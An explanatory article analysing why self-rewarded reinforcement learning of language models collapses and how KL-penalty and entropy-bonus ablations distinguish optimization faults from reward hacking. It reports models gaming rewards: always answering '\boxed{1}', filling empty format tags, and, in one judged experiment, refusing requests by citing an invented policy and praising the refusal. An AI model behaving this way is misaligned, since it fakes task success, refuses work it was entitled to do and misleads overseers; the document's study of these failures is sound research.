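# KL-penalty and entropy-bonus ablations as tests of why self-rewarded training collapses

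## What is self-reward collapse, and what do a KL penalty and an entropy bonus do?

Self-reward collapse is a sharp fall in a language model's true accuracy during training on reasoning problems, while its self-reward stays high or keeps rising. A self-reward is a training reward that comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities instead of from an answer key. For example, it might reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answer or for being confident. Training on a self-reward often raises accuracy at first, and the collapse comes later.

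Collapse in self-rewarded training has two broad explanations, optimization pathology and reward exploitation. An optimization pathology is a fault in how training runs, such as noisy updates, overly large steps, stale samples or a loss of exploration, and it could spoil training even under a correct reward. In reward exploitation, the optimizer works, but the reward rises through behaviour the designer did not want. To tell the two apart, researchers often run an ablation, an experiment that adds, removes or varies one component of training and holds the rest fixed. The usual components are a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, and an entropy bonus, which rewards it for keeping its output distribution spread out. Whether collapse then stops, slows or continues should be evidence about the cause, but the strength of that evidence depends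 on exactly what the two terms penalize and reward.

### Learning from a group of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far, and draws one. This rule for drawing tokens is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Since the draws are random, the same problem yields different solutions on different tries, and reinforcement learning works on those differences. A widely used algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimization. In the version that Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, use, it goes like this:

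1. Take a problem and sample a group of $G$ solutions from the current model.
2. Give each solution a reward $r_i$. With an answer key, that is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group: $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. Change the parameters so that the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of the others less so. A clip on the ratio of new to old probabilities takes away the gain from moving far in a single update.

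The loop then repeats with new problems and samples. Only differences in reward within a group affect the update, so if all eight solutions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing, whether the solutions are all right or all wrong.

### Rewards without an answer key

The majority-vote reward replaces the key with a poll. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sample a group of solutions, extract the final answers, and treat the most common one as if it were correct:

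$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}]$$

So a solution $y$ earns 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. They call the method Self-Rewarded Training.

One of the prompts for which they show their model's outputs asks for the number of positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but it is easy to get 9 by including $45^2 = 2025$, which is just over the limit. Suppose that a model samples eight solutions, of which four end in 9, three in 8 and one in 44. The majority answer is 9, so the four solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the 9s an advantage of +1 and the other solutions, including the three correct ones, an advantage of −1. With an answer key, the 8s would have had an advantage of +1.29 and the rest −0.77. The majority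 vote therefore gives seven of the eight solutions an advantage with the wrong sign.

The next time this problem comes up in training, the model answers 9 slightly more often, and training pushes harder against other answers. When seven of eight solutions agree, the one that differs has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven has +0.38. When all eight agree, every advantage is zero because the rewards are equal.

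Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out the average push for the simplest case: two possible answers, groups of three samples, and a plain policy gradient. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, the log-odds of that answer move on average in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is zero at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, positive above it and negative below, so the more likely answer gains probability whether or not it is correct. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in the general case, the majority-vote reward makes the probability of the model's most likely answer converge to 1, which results in reward hacking if that answer is wrong. This concentration of probability on answers the model was already most likely to give is usually called sharpening.

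In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark of competition mathematics. Training on majority answers can still help, partly because the majority of many samples is right more often than a single sample, so sharpening towards the majority raises pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. (The related measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct.) Training on one problem can also change the model's answers to others, because all problems share the model's parameters. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 wrong majorities had become right, about three times as many as resampling alone would flip.

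The other family of self-rewards needs no vote. Certainty rewards rise with the model's confidence in its own tokens. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the main ones. For a solution $y$ of $|y|$ tokens to a problem $x$, they are:

- Self-certainty: $\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$, the average distance between the uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution. It is high when the model's predictions are sharply peaked.
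- Negative token entropy: $-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the model's uncertainty about token $t$.
- Average log-probability: $\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which He and colleagues list as trajectory-level entropy.
- Probability: $\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the chance of the whole solution.

None of these checks the final answer against anything. They rest on the assumption that a confident model is more often right.

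### A run that collapsed

The best-known example of collapse is a run by Shafayat and colleagues with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics. It was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems, with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and each solution was scored against the majority answer for its problem. The update rule was RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

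For a while the run kept pace with its label control, an otherwise identical run that used the correct answers. The run's accuracy on held-out contest problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the label control's final accuracy. By then, at 16 problems a step, the model had seen between a third and somewhat over half of the training problems, once each. Its accuracy then fell steeply, while the label control kept improving.

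At the same moment, the self-reward and the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model gave the same final answer to every prompt, `\boxed{1}` (these models use the `\boxed` command to mark a final answer). The starting model had approached the question about perfect squares sensibly, by bounding $n$ at 44, but the trained model now output the word "espionage", a dash, and `\boxed{1}`. For other prompts it output other strings of unrelated tokens, also with `\boxed{1}`.

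Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking because the objective rewards agreement, and a model that always answers 1 agrees with itself perfectly on every problem without using the problem text. The curves fit this explanation. An unstable optimizer could also produce the jump in KL divergence, but instability does not obviously explain why the reward rises sharply in the same steps.

Sharpening alone does not explain this outcome either. If training only reinforced each problem's early majority answer, the model would end up with thousands of different fixed answers, some right and some wrong. Ding makes this point about the existing theory, which treats one problem at a time, and attributes the common answer to shared parameters. A change that makes "1" more likely everywhere is rewarded on all the problems at once, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that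 problem.

### Other ways to collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller open model, on the same DAPO problems with each of five self-rewards and found three patterns of failure, depending on the self-reward.

Accuracy declined gradually under the majority vote and self-certainty rewards, which held up longest and did not collapse within one pass through the data. The probability reward produced very short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so each added token lowers it. At 0.9 per token, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has about 0.00003, so the easiest way to get a high reward is to write less. The two rewards that average over tokens, negative token entropy and average log-probability, led to repetition. A phrase that the model has already written several times is very easy to predict, so repeating it raises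 the average.

In the last two cases, the form of the failure can be predicted from the reward formula, which is some evidence that the reward shaped the failure. There is no particular reason to expect a fault in the optimizer alone to produce short answers under a product and long, repetitive ones under an average.

The same reward does not always produce the same outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, extended several self-rewarded runs to ten passes through their training data. Training on self-certainty, which led to a gentle decline for He and colleagues, ended here in confident repetition, with a spike in KL divergence and almost no entropy left. The majority-vote run converged on one answer across whole batches, as in the Shafayat run, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero, but its overall KL divergence stayed low. Divergence rose sharply on the tokens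 of the final answer and much more slowly on the tokens of the reasoning.

A majority-vote collapse can ruin the whole text or mainly affect the final answer. This difference matters a good deal for a KL penalty because the answer is only a few tokens in a solution that may run to thousands.

### What the two added terms charge and pay for

With both regularizers in place, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \alpha\, H(\pi_\theta),$$

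averaged over problems $x$. The first term is the expected reward, here a self-reward. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the other two, and an ablation usually consists of switching one of them on or off, or trying several values.

The KL term compares the model with a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy that is usually the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

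$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows when the model often writes things that the reference would rarely write. Considering only final answers, if the reference gives an answer half the time and training makes it certain, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the reference gives the answer once in a hundred tries, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. A KL penalty is therefore several times larger when the model switches to an answer it hardly ever gave than when it becomes certain of one it already favoured. The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it can discourage a right answer that the starting model seldom gave more than a wrong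 one that it often gave.

The entropy term has no such anchor. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next token, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines it, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. The entropy of a distribution equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is itself a kind of distance penalty. It pulls the model towards choosing tokens at random, whereas the KL penalty pulls it towards the text it used to write. Some researchers use an entropy floor instead, which pays only when entropy drops below a set level and leaves the model alone otherwise.

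In ordinary reinforcement learning, training raises the probability of rewarded outputs, so the distribution narrows and the model stops trying alternatives that might have been better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this in a search agent whose token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. This loss of exploration is an optimization pathology, and an entropy bonus directly counters it.

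When the reward measures certainty, an entropy bonus weakens the self-reward as well as protecting exploration. If the reward is negative token entropy, $-H$, then adding $\alpha H$ gives $-(1-\alpha)H$, which is the same reward at a lower strength (ignoring GRPO's reward rescaling). If a run with the bonus avoids collapse, we can't tell from that result which of the two effects prevented it. The overlap is less direct for the majority-vote reward because it is a different quantity from token entropy.

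### Three kinds of entropy

Researchers use "entropy" for at least three different quantities, and a collapsing model can be low on one and high on another. Token entropy is $H_t$ above, averaged over the text. Answer entropy is the spread of the model's final answers to one problem over many samples. Marginal answer entropy is the spread of final answers pooled over all problems.

This example compares three states of a model whose training set has four problems, each with a different correct answer. The figures are in nats.

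| State of the model | Answer entropy | Marginal answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided: each problem splits evenly between two answers, eight different answers in all | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Sharpened: one fixed answer per problem, four different answers in all | 0 | 1.39 |
| Collapsed: the answer to every problem is 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third states have the same answer entropy but different marginal answer entropy. Subtracting the first column of figures from the second gives the amount of information that an answer carries about its problem. This is 1.39 in the first two states and 0 in the third, which is the collapsed state.

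The second state also occurs in practice. When Shafayat and colleagues applied majority-vote training to only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on a single answer for nearly every problem, and accuracy did not fall. They argue that the model's answers to a small set soon become unanimous, which leaves no further gradient, while a large set keeps providing new problems that push the model towards agreement.

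The table omits token entropy because it can take almost any value in any of the three states. The collapsed Qwen2.5-Math model wrote nearly random tokens before each `\boxed{1}`, so its token entropy was very high while its marginal answer entropy was close to zero. In the majority-vote run of He and colleagues, token entropy fell faster than in training with correct answers. A bonus on token entropy would have rewarded the Qwen model's near-random tokens but worked against the fall in entropy in the majority-vote run.

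A bonus can also target the pooled answers directly. Ding did this in a task with two possible answers, + and −, by adding a multiple of

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the model's probability of answering +, averaged over all the problems in a batch. While the batch is balanced between the two answers, $\bar p$ is one half, the bonus is at its maximum, and it exerts no force, so individual problems remain free to sharpen. It pushes back only when the answers to many problems start to move the same way.

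## What should regularization do to collapse under each explanation?

The case for using these ablations to find the cause of collapse rests on three premises:

1. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus are generic. Neither formula contains any information about the flaw in the reward or about how a model might take advantage of it.
2. Generic terms like these counteract common optimization pathologies. A KL penalty limits how far noisy or oversized updates can carry the model, and an entropy bonus keeps it exploring.
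3. They leave the incentive for reward exploitation in place, since the exploit earns as much reward as before.

Under these premises, the collapse probably comes from an optimization pathology if a regularizer prevents it, and from exploitation if the model keeps gaming the reward despite the regularizer. But every premise has exceptions, and the weakest is the claim that regularizers don't affect exploitation.

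### The competing explanations

Shafayat and colleagues think the collapse in their run was successful optimization. The collapsed policy is optimal under the majority-vote reward, so they find it natural that long training ends there, especially if collapsing is easier than learning to solve the problems. Their argument is only about the reward, which leaves open what a strong KL penalty would do.

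*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also treats collapse as reward hacking (its example is a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem) and offers a proof for a single problem. The proof assumes that the most common answer in each group of samples is always the model's most likely answer, $y^*$. Only $y^*$ then earns a reward, and one step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its log-probability by approximately

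$$\eta \, \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \rVert^2.$$

This is never negative, so the log-probability never falls, and since it can't exceed 0, it must converge. The proof's conclusion that the limit is 0, meaning a probability of 1, needs further argument, because a rising sequence could also converge to a lower value. That argument is easy to supply in the paper's simplified model, where every answer has its own parameter. There the squared norm is at least $(1-\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x))^2$, so the steps can't shrink to zero unless the probability approaches 1.

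The analysis has no sampling noise, stale samples or oversized steps, so it shows that the majority-vote reward can drive a model to a wrong answer without any fault in the optimizer. It doesn't show what a regularizer would do, because it assumes a small KL coefficient and the proof then omits the KL term.

He and colleagues trace the problem to sharpening and suggest that the eventual collapse is a fundamental limitation, not an engineering problem. They also prove a convergence theorem for the majority vote that includes a KL term. If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes some progress, the probability of that answer converges to 1. In the ideal case, the total probability of the other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each iteration. This factor is 0.37 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.90 for $\beta = 10$, so a larger KL coefficient slows the sharpening but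 doesn't stop it.

On this theory, a KL penalty should only delay collapse, but the theorem doesn't show this for an ordinary KL penalty. The theorem's KL term measures distance from the policy at the previous iteration, so it resets at each iteration. The penalty in an ablation usually measures distance from the starting model, and the pull back towards that model strengthens as the trained model moves away.

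Other researchers blame lost entropy. *What Broke & Why* describes this loss as a feedback loop in which a narrower model finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. The loop can occur under any reward, including a correct one, and it ends with a model that is confident and has stopped learning. If this is the cause, an entropy bonus should prevent the collapse. But the loop explains a plateau better than a sharp fall, because a model that stops exploring under a correct reward should mostly keep the right answers it already has.

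*JURY-RL* (2026), which proposes using formal proofs to check the answers that win the vote, ties the loss of entropy to the way GRPO scales rewards. If a share $v$ of the group agrees with the majority answer, the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{dissent}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

As $v$ approaches 1, solutions with the majority answer receive almost no signal, while the penalty on a dissenting solution grows without limit. According to *JURY-RL*, this suppresses exploration and lowers entropy.

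The effect exists but is probably too small to explain collapse fully. With finite groups, the penalty can go no lower than a fixed limit, which is −5.57 even for a group of 32. Dissenting solutions also become rarer as $v$ approaches 1, and their combined weight, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, shrinks towards zero. The same formulas apply when an answer key supplies the rewards and $v$ is the share of correct solutions. The run by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed under RLOO, which lacks this scaling.

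### Four possible results

Adding a regularizer can prevent a collapse, delay it, leave it much as it was or change its form. This is what to expect if only one of the two causes is at work:

| Result | Under an optimization pathology | Under reward exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Expected if the term counteracts the particular fault | Possible if the exploit now costs more than it earns |
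| Delayed | Expected if the term reduces the fault without removing it | Expected if the term slows the model's progress towards the exploit |
| Unaffected | Possible if the term is weak or addresses a different fault | Expected if the term is weak or the exploit costs little under it |
| Changed in form | Unlikely, unless a second fault takes over | Expected if another way to earn the reward is now cheaper |

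Any of these results is possible under either cause. If a pathology causes the collapse, regularization is less certain to prevent it than the argument implies, because the regularizer has to match the fault. An entropy bonus, for instance, does not correct for stale samples.

If collapse changes form under a penalty, that looks like the best evidence for exploitation, because a working optimizer should find another route to the reward when one is penalized. Ye and colleagues derive a case of this for the majority vote, in which a per-token KL penalty leads collapse to concentrate on the final answer, where it adds little to the KL. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens. Switching to a one-token answer that the reference policy gives once in a hundred tries adds 4.6 nats, while shifting every token in the solution by just 0.05 nats adds 50. The vote counts only the final answer, so the larger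 change is unnecessary.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), for example, a model trained on programming problems with a token-entropy reward collapsed into responses of the maximum length. With a KL penalty it collapsed into short responses instead, and its final accuracy was no better. This fits exploitation, but ordinary training settings can also change the form of a collapse, since every run in the paper's comparison of sampling temperatures ended in short responses too. A new form is good evidence of exploitation only if the new behaviour also earns a high self-reward, which there is no particular reason to expect if the collapse is a pathology.

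### Regularizers can also stop exploitation

The main objection to the test is that a regularizer changes the objective. Giving every problem the same answer maximizes the majority-vote reward, but it may not maximize that reward minus a KL penalty. If the penalty on this behaviour is larger than the reward it gains, an optimizer that works correctly will avoid it. The collapse then disappears even though exploitation was the cause, and it could return as soon as someone removes the penalty.

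*Correlated Proxies* (2024) relies on this effect when it uses regularization towards a base policy to prevent reward hacking. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation, the reward is the average speed of all cars. The trained autonomous vehicles block the on-ramps to a highway, which stops the cars on the ramps but lets the rest move so freely that the average rises. A penalty for departing from ordinary human driving would discourage this, because human drivers rarely block on-ramps. But the penalty's success would not show that average speed was a good reward or that a noisy optimizer caused the blocked ramps.

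The objection also casts doubt on the idea that these terms are generic. A KL penalty does not use the majority vote, but a model that gives the same answer to everything is very far from any sensible starting model, so distance from that model detects this exploit well. A bonus on marginal answer entropy targets the exploit even more specifically, so its success would be very little evidence about whether the optimizer was at fault. With certainty rewards, a token-entropy bonus can partly cancel the reward.

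If a regularizer prevents collapse, the reward may still be the cause. But the two explanations differ in how strong the regularizer needs to be. To stop exploitation, the penalty has to outweigh the extra reward the model gets from the exploit. If the cause is instead an optimization pathology, such as occasional bad updates or a gradual loss of exploration, a light penalty may be enough, even one far too small to compete with the reward. Prevention by a light penalty is therefore much better evidence of a pathology than prevention by a heavy one.

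When regularization prevents collapse, the resulting accuracy also matters. If a regularized run keeps improving alongside its label control, the regularizer has apparently removed an obstacle to learning. If accuracy stays near its starting level, the penalty may have kept the model too close to the reference policy to learn or to exploit the reward, which would happen under either explanation.

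A pathology that doesn't depend on the reward should eventually damage the label control too. If only the self-rewarded run collapses, exploitation becomes more likely, although a self-reward could also aggravate a fault that stays harmless when the reward is based on correct answers.

Conversely, a run that collapses despite regularization is evidence of exploitation only if there is some reason to think the regularizer was strong enough to fix an unstable optimizer. A regularizer that is too weak leaves either cause in place. The run by Shafayat and colleagues, for example, collapsed despite its small KL penalty. That result alone doesn't establish exploitation, because such a small penalty might not have restrained an unstable optimizer either.

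### How far should a result move our beliefs?

An example with invented numbers shows how these objections affect the test. Suppose 200 runs collapse without regularization, 100 because of an optimization pathology and 100 because of exploitation. Adding a regularizer prevents collapse in 80 of the pathology runs and, because it also makes the exploit less attractive, in 60 of the exploitation runs.

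Before the ablation, a run picked at random from the 200 is equally likely to involve a pathology or exploitation. If the regularizer prevents the collapse, the run is one of 140, of which 80 had a pathology. The probability of a pathology rises from 0.5 to 0.57, which hardly justifies the experiment. If the run still collapses, it is one of 60, of which 40 involve exploitation, so the probability of exploitation rises to 0.67.

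Collapse surviving regularization is more informative than regularization preventing it. Survival is twice as likely under exploitation as under a pathology (0.4 against 0.2), while prevention is only a third more likely under a pathology than under exploitation (0.8 against 0.6). It would therefore take eight independent preventions to make a pathology 90% likely, but only four independent survivals to make exploitation that likely. Repeated ablations on one model with one dataset are not independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

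These figures depend heavily on the strength of the regularizer. Suppose a light penalty prevents collapse in 60 of the pathology runs but only 10 of the exploitation runs. Observing prevention then raises the probability of a pathology to 0.86. If a heavy penalty prevents collapse in 95 and 90 runs respectively, the same observation leaves the probability at 0.51. In this example, the finding that "KL regularization prevented collapse" is much stronger evidence about the cause when the penalty is light.

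Delay is the least informative result. Almost anything that slows the model's movement, including a lower learning rate, will postpone a collapse, whether the model is drifting because of noise or moving toward an exploit. If delay is equally likely under both explanations, observing it doesn't favor either one. Delay is also easy to mistake for prevention. If a penalty moves a collapse from step 600 to step 1,500, an experimenter who stops at step 1,000 won't see it.

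When a regularizer delays collapse, comparing the runs with and without it at equal self-reward is slightly more informative than comparing them at equal step counts. If accuracy starts to fall at the same self-reward in both runs, the regularizer has probably only slowed training. If the regularized run reaches a higher self-reward with its accuracy intact, the regularizer has changed something besides the speed of training.

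### Can both causes be present?

Published definitions of reward hacking do not support assigning each run a single cause, as the Bayesian example does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) uses the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

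The majority-vote reward fails this condition. A model that answers each problem correctly on 60% of its tries gets an average self-reward of about 0.6 when groups are large. If it switches to answering "1" to every problem, its self-reward rises to 1 and its accuracy drops to almost zero.

Nearly every imperfect reward fails the condition, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Their result covers rewards that are fixed functions of behaviour, whereas a majority-vote reward changes with the model. If hackability is that common in principle, it can't alone explain why one run collapsed at step 600 and another did not.

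*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking in a way that is easier to apply to a particular run. Under its definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

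If the base policy is the starting model, the final state of the Shafayat run easily meets this definition, but the early part of its decline does not. The model's accuracy peaked at about twice the starting model's, so it had to lose roughly half of its peak accuracy before it was worse than the starting model.

Both definitions compare what a policy earns under two rewards, regardless of how the optimizer arrived at that policy. An optimization pathology is a fault in the training process, so a run can have both a pathology and reward hacking. For example, a series of bad updates might push the model towards an exploit that the reward then reinforces, and the result would still be reward hacking under either definition.

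Experiments also suggest that the reward and the optimizer can both contribute to collapse. When He and colleagues reduced their mini-batch size from 64 to 1, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps. They attribute this to stale rewards, since the model had already changed by the time many of the updates were made. With the most stable settings they could find, training still collapsed, but at around 1,000 steps. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* similarly reports that making three passes of updates over each set of samples, instead of one, greatly accelerated the collapse into maximum-length responses. In these cases, the optimizer settings strongly affected when collapse happened, but the reward could still have caused it.

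Ding has a mathematical model in which the two contributions are separate quantities. Each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems also share one that pushes their answers in the same direction. With $N$ problems, each one receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, so it takes longer to settle on an answer when $N$ is large. The shared parameter collects the signal from every problem, and any small push it gives grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$, for as long as the problems remain undecided. More problems therefore give the shared push more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, approximately

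$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

it wins and they all end up with the same answer. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared coupling, and $G$ is larger when the starting model is less certain of its answers. The remaining quantity, $\delta$, is the size of the initial push, which comes from the random sampling of answers and problems during training.

Noise in the optimizer thus starts the collapse, and the self-reward makes it grow. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, reducing the noise helps only slightly. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the critical number by half, for example from 1,000 problems to 1,500. But training on 1,200 problems would then lead to collapse at the higher noise level and not at the lower one. In this ablation, reducing the noise would prevent the collapse completely, even though all of the growth had come from the self-reward.

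## Does the test give the right answer where the cause is already known?

The probabilities in the 200-run example were invented, but we can check the argument on real training runs that didn't use self-reward and whose cause of failure is clearer. When a model is rewarded for correct answers, it has little to exploit, so a failure is probably an optimization pathology and a suitable regularizer should prevent it. If the model instead learns to fool a flawed judge that supplies the reward, the cause is exploitation, and the failure should persist despite regularization.

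### A very light KL penalty under correct answers

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL, a family of small open models that accept video, to answer questions about room layouts. The model earned an accuracy reward for matching an answer key drawn from 3D annotations of scanned rooms. If the prompt asked it to reason or observe before answering, it also earned a format reward of 1 for putting its text inside the requested tags.

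Liao and colleagues found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a penalty with a coefficient of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. They illustrate the collapse with the format reward curve, so the model apparently stopped earning even the easiest part of its reward. This differs from self-reward collapse, because a model exploiting its reward would have kept earning it. The curve alone therefore makes a training pathology likely, and the ablation supports this conclusion.

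It isn't clear why such a light penalty worked. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats adds a penalty of only 0.01, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. The penalty may matter most once a run has started to fail. When every sample in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the penalty supplies the only gradient, so even a weak penalty can pull the model back toward the reference model.

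The 2B model's average score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, rose from 23.3 before training to 35.4 in the best trained version, so the penalty protected the model without preventing it from learning.

The same model also gamed its rewards. One prompt told it to write its observations inside a pair of tags and then give its answer. Some samples contained empty tags followed by an answer, which still satisfied the format. Liao and colleagues responded with a reward for length, and some outputs then earned it by adding more empty tags. Liao and colleagues report a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and mention no other value for these runs, so the penalty was probably on, though they don't say so directly.

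If the penalty was on, then one light penalty fixed a collapse but left reward exploitation in place, with the same model family, data and optimizer, as the test predicts. But the exploitation appeared only in some samples and did not dominate the run. There is also no matching run without the penalty, so the penalty may have made exploitation rarer.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of problem. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, supports this. Mistral trained on mathematics and code problems with correct answers, found that a KL penalty mostly hindered training, and removed it. Leaving out the penalty therefore seems to expose an instability that only some training setups have, and is not a fault in itself.

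### A judge that the model learns to fool

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The reward came from a judge, a language model that scores each response from 0 to 9. The judges were Qwen3 models that they fine-tuned on scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was also the "gold-standard" judge, which scored the trained models but did not supply their rewards.

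The largest judge that scored without reasoning first had 14 billion parameters. It agreed closely with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, scoring 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, but it was still easy to exploit. Most of the models trained against judges of this kind eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, and all of them scored poorly with the gold judge by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak before it, which is further evidence that the reward caused the decline.

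Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14B judge with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and compared these runs with the original run at 0. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The largest weight was 1,000 times the one that fixed the collapse in the visual-spatial runs. The tasks and models differ, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is in the direction the test predicts.

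The results from the training judge are less clear. Liu and colleagues write that models achieved high rewards from this judge when the penalty weight was larger than 0.01. A penalty should have the opposite effect, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". If so, heavier penalties limited the model's rewards from the training judge but didn't preserve its performance with the gold judge.

Another experiment in the paper shows how much this diagnosis depends on the outside measure. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising. The trained Llama model had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal, and the gold judge scored these responses highly. The gold scores fell in the KL experiment, so this problem doesn't undermine the diagnosis there. An answer key for mathematics is much harder to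 exploit in this way.

The KL result matches an earlier one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a similar design. A "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward, and a model was trained against a proxy that imitated the gold model. Whatever the penalty, runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence from the starting model. A heavier penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much like stopping training early. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

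A penalty can thus hide exploitation through early stopping. If it is heavy enough to halt a run near the peak of the curve, the final gold score looks fine even though the proxy was at fault. None of the weights that Liu and colleagues tried seems to have been that heavy, so the test gave the right answer partly because of the range they chose.

The curve suggests comparing runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model, as well as at equal self-reward. If the regularized run is more accurate at the same divergence, the penalty has done more than slow training.

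*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports a result that weakens the argument's third premise, that generic stabilizers don't affect exploitation. Its optimizer, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its own recent version. This limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit KL penalty did, though the paper does not establish why.

### Entropy bonuses under correct answers

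An entropy bonus is meant to counter the loss of exploration, so by the test's logic it should work when the reward comes from correct answers.

The entropy-bonus test did not give the right answer in *Magistral*. Mistral added an entropy bonus while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data was only mathematics, but rose out of control with the same coefficient when the data mixed mathematics and code. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found the bonus hard to control. Entropy rose faster with larger coefficients, within a range from 0.0001 to 0.01. In two runs with identical settings and a coefficient of 0.001, the bonus's effect depended heavily on the training data.

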